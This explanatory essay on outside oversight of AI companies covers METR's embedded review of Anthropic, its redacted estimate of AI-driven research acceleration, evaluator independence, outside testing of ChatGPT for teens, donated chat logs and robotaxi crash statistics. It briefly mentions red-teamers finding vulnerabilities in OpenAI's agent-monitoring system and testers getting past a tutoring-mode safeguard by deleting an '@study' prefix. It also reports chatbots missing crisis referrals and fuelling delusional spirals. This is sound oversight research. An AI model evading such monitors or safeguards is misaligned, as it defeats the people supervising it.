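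METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

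That last right gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because METR can embarrass it for redacting too much. However, METR can't reverse a redaction, and the categories are open to interpretation. "Information about model architectures" might cover anything from a few technical details to most of the evidence on why a model improved.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help with the main weakness of embedded work, because a second evaluator could run the same test and compare the results.

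### The conditions in the open letter

A month earlier, on September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of watchdog groups, had published a letter setting out evaluators' own conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table compares the letter's main conditions, as described in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), with Anthropic's arrangement.

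| Condition | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|
| The same access as an internal assessor | Largely met on paper |
| Freedom to publish | Partly met: Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Evaluators with different perspectives and specialities | Under way, with METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Access to the board and other governing bodies | Not among the terms Сизов lists |
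| Protection from retaliation | Not among the terms Сизов lists |
| Independence from the company | Disputed |

Access to the board matters most when managers don't want to hear about a problem, because the evaluator then needs to report it to someone above them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could play this part. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the Trust could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. METR later reviewed parts of that report anyway.

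METR belongs to the coalition behind the conditions and is also the first to benefit from them, so somebody else should judge whether Anthropic has met them. METR's interest isn't a reason to reject the conditions, since any serious outside reviewer would want most of them.

### OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said in September that he would welcome evaluators with employee-level access. In October METR published the results of a smaller exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. An exercise like this can show that one safeguard has vulnerabilities, but evaluators who spend three weeks on one system can check far less than a permanent team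 that can look into any claim.

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it much more control over publication than Anthropic has under its arrangement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with assessors who test models before release. Assessors had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. The agreements also classed an unreleased model's outputs, and any work an assessor created using that model, as confidential. An assessor who found a serious fault in an unreleased model would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to describe it.

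OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after such a review. Checking accuracy is useful because outsiders sometimes make mistakes, but a dispute about accuracy may actually be about how to interpret the evidence.

The company's review of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 seems to have done little damage. Sato, a METR employee, explained that the redactions covered some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist" and some context about an interim report. The redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Sato considered the review reasonable because METR did not intend the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A permanent team that checks whether a company keeps its promises needs stronger terms.

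### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

METR's most detailed work with Anthropic's internal records concerns the speed of AI research. This is a safety question because AI that speeds up its own development leaves people less time to find problems in each new model. The records come from the company's internal research, not from deployment, but outsiders have the same difficulty checking them.

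In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its internal research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR tested this claim in two documents published on November 5, a review of the August report and a new estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

#### The data and the estimate

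METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, starting before Amodei's pledge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 working weeks in total. METR staff held around 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. A METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work.

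Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

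That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR made in its analysis, such as which models to include and how to treat task difficulty. Different choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The starting date may also matter, because Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

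Most of the METR team concluded, from the benchmarks and other evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it was very unsure, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a number.

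Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Internal scores for unreleased models make that explanation less likely and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Working inside the company also gave METR evidence from informal Slack polls, in which employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR rightly treated this evidence with caution. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, so individual speed is a poor guide to how fast the company's models improve.

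#### The August risk report

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for faster AI research.

METR had also read a private version of the report, which was less confident than the public one. According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave Anthropic's central estimate as just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been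 more informative than "less than two".

METR has the better argument here. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, and the company had a reason to lean towards a lower number. But 1.97 and 1.2 are both less than two, and readers would worry much more about the first. Readers of the public version couldn't have known that Anthropic was so close to the threshold, or that the company thought it might have crossed it.

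METR's "twice as fast" doesn't directly refute the August claim, because the two numbers use different comparisons. Anthropic compared research that uses AI with the same research without it. METR's new estimate compares the recent pace with an earlier one, whatever caused the change. Suppose the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without that contribution, the pace would still have risen to 1.2 times its old level, so the extra help from AI multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so the total effect of AI would be larger than 1.7, but METR's estimate doesn't show by how much. METR's criticism of the August report is convincing because it uses Anthropic's own private figures.

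Cotra went further than METR's review. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", judging from the new assessment and the company's safety policy.

#### The redacted evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely and could say whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. They also included a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

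For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier for its embedded evaluators. The work had begun before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR's future reports will show whether the narrower terms lead to fewer redactions.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive.

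The explanation is plausible, since competitors would want records of what made training more efficient. But it would justify hiding almost any good evidence on this subject, because rivals could use evidence of why a lab got faster to speed up their own work. Anthropic could publish some of this evidence after a delay, for instance after a year if the training method has lost most of its commercial value by then.

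Readers who cannot see the redacted evidence can still be fairly confident that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on benchmarks since October 2025, because even METR's lowest alternative estimate was above 1. The claim that the pace roughly doubled depends much more on METR's judgement, since the published benchmark analysis is compatible with a far smaller increase. Readers have even less evidence for how much of the increase was caused by AI. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

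The redacted evidence doesn't necessarily make the case stronger, although Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it does. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. METR's estimate already accounts for the redacted evidence, so readers have no reason to raise the number further based on what they imagine it contains.

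The redactions are not good evidence of a cover-up either. METR published its conclusion, including its criticism of Anthropic, so outsiders have less reason to suspect bad news than they often do when a company withholds a result. But the public cannot test that conclusion. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A less drastic step would be to let a second evaluator analyse the same unredacted records without first seeing METR's estimate. If the second team also arrived at about two, readers would depend less on the judgement of one small group.

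### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on outside assessment of AI companies, proposes four levels of confidence that an audit can justify. At the first, auditors examine one system for a limited time, with limited non-public information. At the second, they see more of that information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. The upper two levels move towards continuous checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The fourth level requires this resistance to deception.

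The OpenAI contracts from 2025 fit the first level because they cover tests of individual models before release. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research had roughly second-level access, since the team compared a public report with its private version and questioned staff about internal data. But the assessment covered one subject rather than the whole company.

The permanent METR team could come closer to continuous checking. A permanent presence alone wouldn't bring it to the third or fourth level, since the evaluators might still see only the records that employees choose to show them. To guard against deception, METR would need to extract records directly from the company's systems, compare them with copies that the company can't alter, and choose what to inspect without warning the company. METR has no legal right to the data, unlike the auditors of very large platforms in the EU.

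A lower level is enough for many claims, because a company that has made an honest mistake in its arithmetic will usually hand over the records that reveal it. The higher levels matter when the company has a strong reason to mislead and a wrong answer would do serious harm.

### Payment, selection and dependence on the company

SE Gyges (2026) made the harshest criticism of the arrangement before it started. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges answered no because METR lacks independence, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

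The worry about payment is the easiest to answer. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is a donor-supported organisation that accepts no compensation for its evaluations. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing any one company's cooperation. It does accept free tokens, which are credits for using a company's models, and at Anthropic it used them mostly to analyse data. This dependence is small, but needing a company's models for its work gives an evaluator one more reason to stay on good terms with that company.

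OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. That rules out the most direct kind of pressure, but an assessor who hopes for another contract may still hesitate to publish harsh findings. Banning payment could leave the field to a few organisations, because smaller groups without wealthy donors may not be able to work for free. The company could instead pay into an independent fund that chooses the assessors.

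Anthropic lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends partly on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

Personal ties are harder to deal with. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who lived with or dated someone at a company they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. People also move between AI companies and evaluators. Miles Brundage, who founded another member of the AI Evaluator Forum, used to work at OpenAI.

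The usual reply is that few people understand advanced AI well enough to evaluate it, and many of them have worked at the same companies or know each other. This is a good reason not to exclude everyone with a past connection, but a weaker one for putting someone on a team that examines a close friend's work. METR could keep people off assessments where they have such a close tie and publish each team member's ties. A waiting period before evaluators take jobs at companies they have assessed would also help.

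METR's record is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic, which chose METR itself, picked a lenient evaluator. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. An internal survey had too few participants and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic gave METR deeper access after this, which suggests that it wasn't looking for automatic approval.

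The worry about staffing is more convincing. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they can't follow everything that happens at a large AI company and will often depend on employees to tell them where to look. METR should therefore publish a list of the areas it examined in each period, so that readers don't mistake a lack of criticism for a finding that there were no problems.

The most serious problem is still that embedded evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes a report. Anthropic would hurt its reputation by ending METR's access, because it made its promise publicly. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can keep that pledge and still replace one evaluator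 with another. A fixed term, a public explanation for any early termination and a right for METR to report refused requests would make it harder for the company to pressure METR quietly, though only a law could give an evaluator the power to stay against the company's wishes.

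## Collecting evidence without the company's permission

A company can withdraw an embedded evaluator's access. Researchers who collect their own evidence don't depend on that access, although they see much less. They can test a product as customers, ask users to donate their chat histories, count incidents in public reports, or read records that a court orders a company to hand over.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
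|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | That a failure occurs under stated conditions | The testers choose the prompts, so the results give no rate for ordinary use |
| Donated histories and browser panels | How often something happens among volunteers | People who donate differ from people who don't |
| Public incident reports | How many incidents somebody reported | No count of users or miles to divide by |
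| Court discovery | What a company measured and knew | Lawyers choose the documents, and judges may seal them |

### Testing the product from outside

Researchers often test a service by running sock-puppet accounts and recording what it shows or says to each one. One repeatable failure refutes a claim that a safeguard always works.

Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers this way. In October 2026, it published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which describes more than 4,000 prompts. Testers sent about half of them before the version launched on August 18 and half afterwards.

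Some of the findings are easy to confirm. For example, parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode. The setting adds the prefix "@study" to each message, and when testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI's help page describes Study Hours only as a default for new chats, so the finding contradicts what a parent might assume more than what OpenAI promised.

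The results on crisis support are harder to interpret. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a referral. ChatGPT pointed to a hotline, a professional or another medical resource in 77% of these cases before the launch and 74% after. The report's summary correctly says that the new version missed more than one in four referrals, but the old version missed nearly as many. With 201 prompts, chance could easily produce a three-point difference.

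The share of replies that named a hotline fell further, from 33% to 23%. It fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance-use prompts. ChatGPT told teenagers to involve a trusted adult 94% of the time, up from 87%. Whether support got worse overall depends on which kind of help matters most. According to the report, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused any of these changes.

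The dispute over parental alerts, mentioned earlier, involves a similar problem. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, lasting up to an hour. The parent accounts received no alerts in these tests, but received four in longer tests that ran for weeks. The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI answered that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work.

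OpenAI's point weakens that conclusion. The accounts with weeks of history had presumably also been linked for much longer than three hours, so both explanations predict alerts on old accounts and none on new ones. Some of the new accounts had passed the three-hour mark, but the report doesn't say how many. If there were five, and each had probability p of producing an alert, the chance of no alerts would be (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 45%. Five accounts without alerts would therefore rule out an alert rate above about 45% at the 5% level. A 45% rate would be poor for a suicide alert, but the result wouldn't show that alerts never work on new accounts. Testers could distinguish the two explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

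ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute says it has complete editorial independence. The institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", so OpenAI's funding evidently didn't make this rating lenient.

Testers can make their prompts more realistic by taking them from real conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) cut transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals with chatbots into 677 conversation histories and had current models write the next replies. It found that the models still showed behaviours linked to such spirals. Anyone with the histories can run the same test on the next model. However, each history contains replies from an older chatbot, and the conversation might never have reached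 that point with a new model.

### Donated histories and browser panels

ChatGPT users can export their own conversations, and Europeans have a legal right to a copy of their data. Researchers can therefore ask users for records that OpenAI won't share.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A script on each participant's computer removed names and email addresses before upload. The researchers identified 15,555 conversations about health and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, score the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. About 22% of the health conversations contained at least one reply scored 3 or less, which the researchers call high-risk. That is about 1.7% of all donated conversations.

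The histories also allowed a test that is hard to run with new accounts. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers gave Gemini what the user had revealed earlier, such as a chronic illness. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13–17 percentage points, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe turned out to be risky for that user. The change was largest for fitness advice, because an exercise plan that suits a healthy adult can injure someone who has just had surgery.

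These are a language model's judgements of risk, and the study has no data on whether anyone came to harm. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete problem in every one. But Gemini had already flagged these conversations, and a reader who expects a problem is more likely to find one. A review by clinicians who didn't know the scores would have been a stronger test.

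The study gives each conversation the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations have more chances to count as high-risk. If every reply had a 3% chance of a low score, 6% of conversations with two replies would be high-risk, but 46% of those with 20 replies would be. The study found that the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list longer conversations as one possible reason. A rate per reply would help show whether the advice itself got worse.

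The participants were crowdworkers, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men, so the study can't estimate a rate for any country's population. Even among crowdworkers, many don't donate their ChatGPT histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on an earlier study that recruited 2,884 regular ChatGPT users, of whom 767 (27%) finished it and donated their histories.

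If the people who donate are unusual, the estimate will be wrong however many donate. Suppose 10% of users have a certain problem and are twice as likely as others to donate. They will make up 18% of donors (0.2 / 1.1).

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) measured this bias. The researchers surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and offered them a browser extension that exported their chats and let them remove sensitive passages. The 237 people who donated tended to have used chatbots for longer and to tell them more about themselves. Those who reported higher well-being or more intense use were less likely to donate, so the logs probably overrepresent unhappy users and underrepresent the heaviest ones. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who donates, based on survey answers from donors and non-donors. Such a model can adjust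 for factors the survey covers, such as age or loneliness, but factors it doesn't cover, such as embarrassment about a particular chat, are much harder to correct for.

Donated logs can still be more realistic than other public data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses the chat histories of 300 people who requested their data from OpenAI under EU law. Their conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average, because people return to the same chat. The average was 0.2 hours in WildChat, the public collection on which OpenAI's economists tested their classifiers. A classifier that works on WildChat may do worse on long conversations, where delusions and dependence are more likely to develop.

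Donated logs can also be fabricated, or incomplete because users deleted chats before exporting them. Journalists referred some of the 19 participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* after investigating the events in their logs, and the reporting corroborated those events. Few larger studies could check donors this closely.

A browser panel collects similar evidence in real time. Volunteers install an extension that copies what a website shows them, so researchers don't depend on the company's export tool. Panels have the same problem with volunteers and miss what people do in phone apps.

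### Public incident reports

A public list of incidents can alert people to a danger, but it rarely shows whether a product is becoming safer. Reports of chatbot harm could double because the product got worse, because twice as many people used it, or because journalists started looking for cases. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats incident reports as a form of surveillance and argues that studies which also measure exposure, such as miles driven, are stronger evidence for comparing risks.

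*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how much incident trends can depend on the denominator. The number of self-driving incidents in a public database rose very slightly from 2014 to 2025. When the researchers divided incidents by miles driven, for the four years with mileage data, the trend was downward. Neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change. The mileage data also covered only California, while the incidents came from several places, so the average rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles is unreliable too.

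### Records from lawsuits

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A judge can order a company to produce records it would not give a researcher, such as unpublished experiments or a classifier's error rates. Meta's unpublished research on people who stopped using Facebook became public through a court filing.

OpenAI may have to produce similar records. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. To prove this, the states will want to know what the company had measured. They could ask for the counts behind its 0.15% suicide figure, its internal tests of parental alerts, and any warnings from staff.

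Discovery can also produce large samples. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant and that sharing them would invade users' privacy. A random sample of that size would be very good for estimating how common a problem is, but only the lawyers and their experts may use it, and only for the lawsuit.

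Most documents from discovery stay confidential unless a party files them in court or a judge unseals them. If the states settle, the public may never see the records. The states could make publication a condition of the settlement, as they did with tobacco companies in 1998.

### Driverless-car crash rates

Driverless cars are a good case to work through in full, because outsiders can combine Waymo's published mileage with crash reports from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and choose their own human benchmark. The result is a ratio:

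ratio = crashes observed / (miles driven × human crashes per mile)

The denominator is the number of crashes that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. If a fleet has 5 crashes where human drivers would be expected to have 20, the ratio is 0.25, or 75% fewer crashes.

With so few crashes, luck matters. Analysts usually assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. If a fleet would have μ crashes on average, the chance of exactly k is:

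e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

The 95% interval for the fleet's true average runs from 1.62 to 11.67, because an average of 1.62 gives a 2.5% chance of five or more crashes and an average of 11.67 gives a 2.5% chance of five or fewer. Dividing by 20 gives an interval of about 0.08 to 0.58 for the ratio, which excludes equal risk (a ratio of 1).

Now suppose the analysts picked the wrong comparison, and human drivers would really have had only 10 crashes. With the same fleet data, the ratio becomes 0.5 and the interval about 0.16 to 1.17, which no longer excludes equal risk. The first interval did not reflect this possible error because it covers only chance variation in the number of crashes and is calculated as if the human benchmark were exactly right.

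#### Waymo's comparison

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo's safety page cites. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Waymo's rates of crashes with any injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment were significantly lower than the human benchmark. Its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

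Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. These rates imply about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Luck can't explain the gap. The confidence interval would include equal risk only if the true human rate were about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark.

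The benchmark depends on Waymo's adjustments. One accounts for unreported crashes, using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Another accounts for location, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

Comparing a driverless fleet with the national rate of crashes, rather than of crashed vehicles, can make the fleet look worse than it is. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure.

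#### Independent reanalyses

The 68% reduction that IIHS found is based on 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, according to the full study, *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). At the human crash rate, there would have been about 203 crashes, so the ratio of actual to expected crashes was 0.32, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

For injury crashes, the two analyses reach nearly the same overall reduction from very different rates:

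| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's website, all cities | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| IIHS, all cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo's website, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| IIHS, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times as high as IIHS's. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since IIHS averages over the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's crash rate is also higher on its website than in the IIHS analysis, partly because the website counts any alleged injury, while IIHS leaves out crashes it thinks a person wouldn't have reported. It would be unfair to compare Waymo's crash rate from one analysis with the human rate from the other.

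The IIHS result for San Francisco also rests on few crashes. Its rates imply about 5 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 20, nearly the same numbers as in the invented example. Some reduction is likely, but five crashes are too few to tell whether it is 50% or 90%.

Teoh and colleagues had to judge from written descriptions which crashes people would have reported, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions. Among the crashes they classed as not reportable, 16% had some police involvement. If that share holds for Waymo's driverless cars, the count of 64 omits about 49 such crashes. Adding them all would shrink the reduction from 68% to about 44%, which is still a large reduction. The test is harsh because police may take an interest in a minor bump when a robotaxi is involved.

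Both analyses rely on the mileage Waymo reports. The IIHS result would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles while reporting 50 million. Regulators could remove the doubt by making every company report its miles, as IIHS recommends.

Neither analysis adjusts for time of day. A separate study by Waymo found that human crash rates on ordinary streets peak between midnight and 4 am. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the adjustment would favour Waymo.

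*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash, so it doesn't need mileage data. Jang gathered 2,450 incidents from all the companies that report automated-driving crashes to NHTSA, and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. A language model sorted the companies' descriptions by crash type. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes.

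This fits Waymo's finding of large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but a crash type's share of all crashes doesn't establish its rate. A fleet whose cars were constantly hit from behind would also have a small share of single-vehicle crashes.

Jang also found sources of bias in the federal data. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, while the other vehicle needed one in 159. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even after a light bump, so using towing as a measure of severity would make the automated cars look worse. Empty cars bias the comparison in the other direction. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in injury severity between automated and human-driven vehicles. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it doesn't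 show that the automated cars drive better.

Insurance claims provide another check on the crash counts. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles that found Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Against newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the comparison with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

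Some critics object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the IIHS result under a headline calling the human safety bar "way too low". The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi can beat it and still make mistakes that a careful driver wouldn't. Analysts can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The average is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi is as safe as it could be.

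#### Tesla's figures

Tesla's best-known safety figures describe driver-assistance software that a person must supervise, so they measure the software and the driver together. In its Vehicle Safety Report, Tesla counts a crash if an airbag or other restraint deployed and the software was on within five seconds of the impact. For years it compared its crash rate with a national average that included milder crashes. Drivers also use the software heavily on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Both differences make the software look better than a like-for-like comparison would.

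In late 2025 Tesla began separating major from minor collisions and explaining its method more fully, but it published only totals. Waymo lists the federal report number of every crash it counts, so an outsider can dispute its treatment of a particular crash, which Tesla's totals don't allow.

Tesla also reports miles per crash, which makes improvements hard to compare. Waymo explains that adding 250,000 miles per crash means 25% fewer crashes when the starting figure is 750,000, but 50% fewer when it is 250,000.

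### Legal risks and safe harbours

Researchers who work without permission often risk breaking a company's terms of service. For example, adults who test protections for teenagers have to register as teenagers. A company can respond by closing their accounts. Losing an account harms research on chatbots more than research on public websites, because researchers can't see a chatbot's answers without access to the service. Stanford HAI reports that companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws. Leading AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

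Social media companies have disabled researchers' accounts and taken researchers to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who hadn't agreed to take part, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. X, whose terms prohibited scraping, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but small nonprofits still have to pay lawyers to defend such suits.

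Governments can also put pressure on researchers. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and two leaders of HateAid, a German nonprofit. Ahmed, who lived in the United States as a permanent resident, sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The department objected to what it considered censorship rather than to research, but these groups do both research and campaigning, so a foreign academic who publishes unwelcome findings about a platform can't be sure the government won't treat that work as censorship too.

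More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to punish good-faith research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the paper behind Stanford HAI's brief, proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who follow rules for reporting flaws responsibly, and not to close their accounts for testing. The paper also compares the policies of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection. People who look for security holes in ordinary software already have similar promises from many companies, along with protection under a US Justice Department policy.

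Companies can object that attackers will pose as researchers. A request for help with a weapon looks the same whether a scientist or a criminal types it, and a company that ignores such requests could miss a real threat. The paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, and that companies should let anyone they suspend appeal. Vetting would help keep out impostors, but it would suit established academics better than journalists or independent testers, who also find serious flaws.

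Facebook's privacy objection is strongest against panels and scraping, which may collect data about people who never agreed to take part. It hardly applies to testers who talk to a chatbot from their own accounts. A company may also worry that researchers will publish a way around a safeguard before the company can fix the flaw. Giving the company a fixed period of notice before publication would address this, provided the company can't keep extending it.

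Even a generous safe harbour would bind only the company that offered it. It couldn't stop a government from refusing a researcher a visa, and it wouldn't require the company to hand over any data.

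## Testing whether the supplied data are complete and accurate

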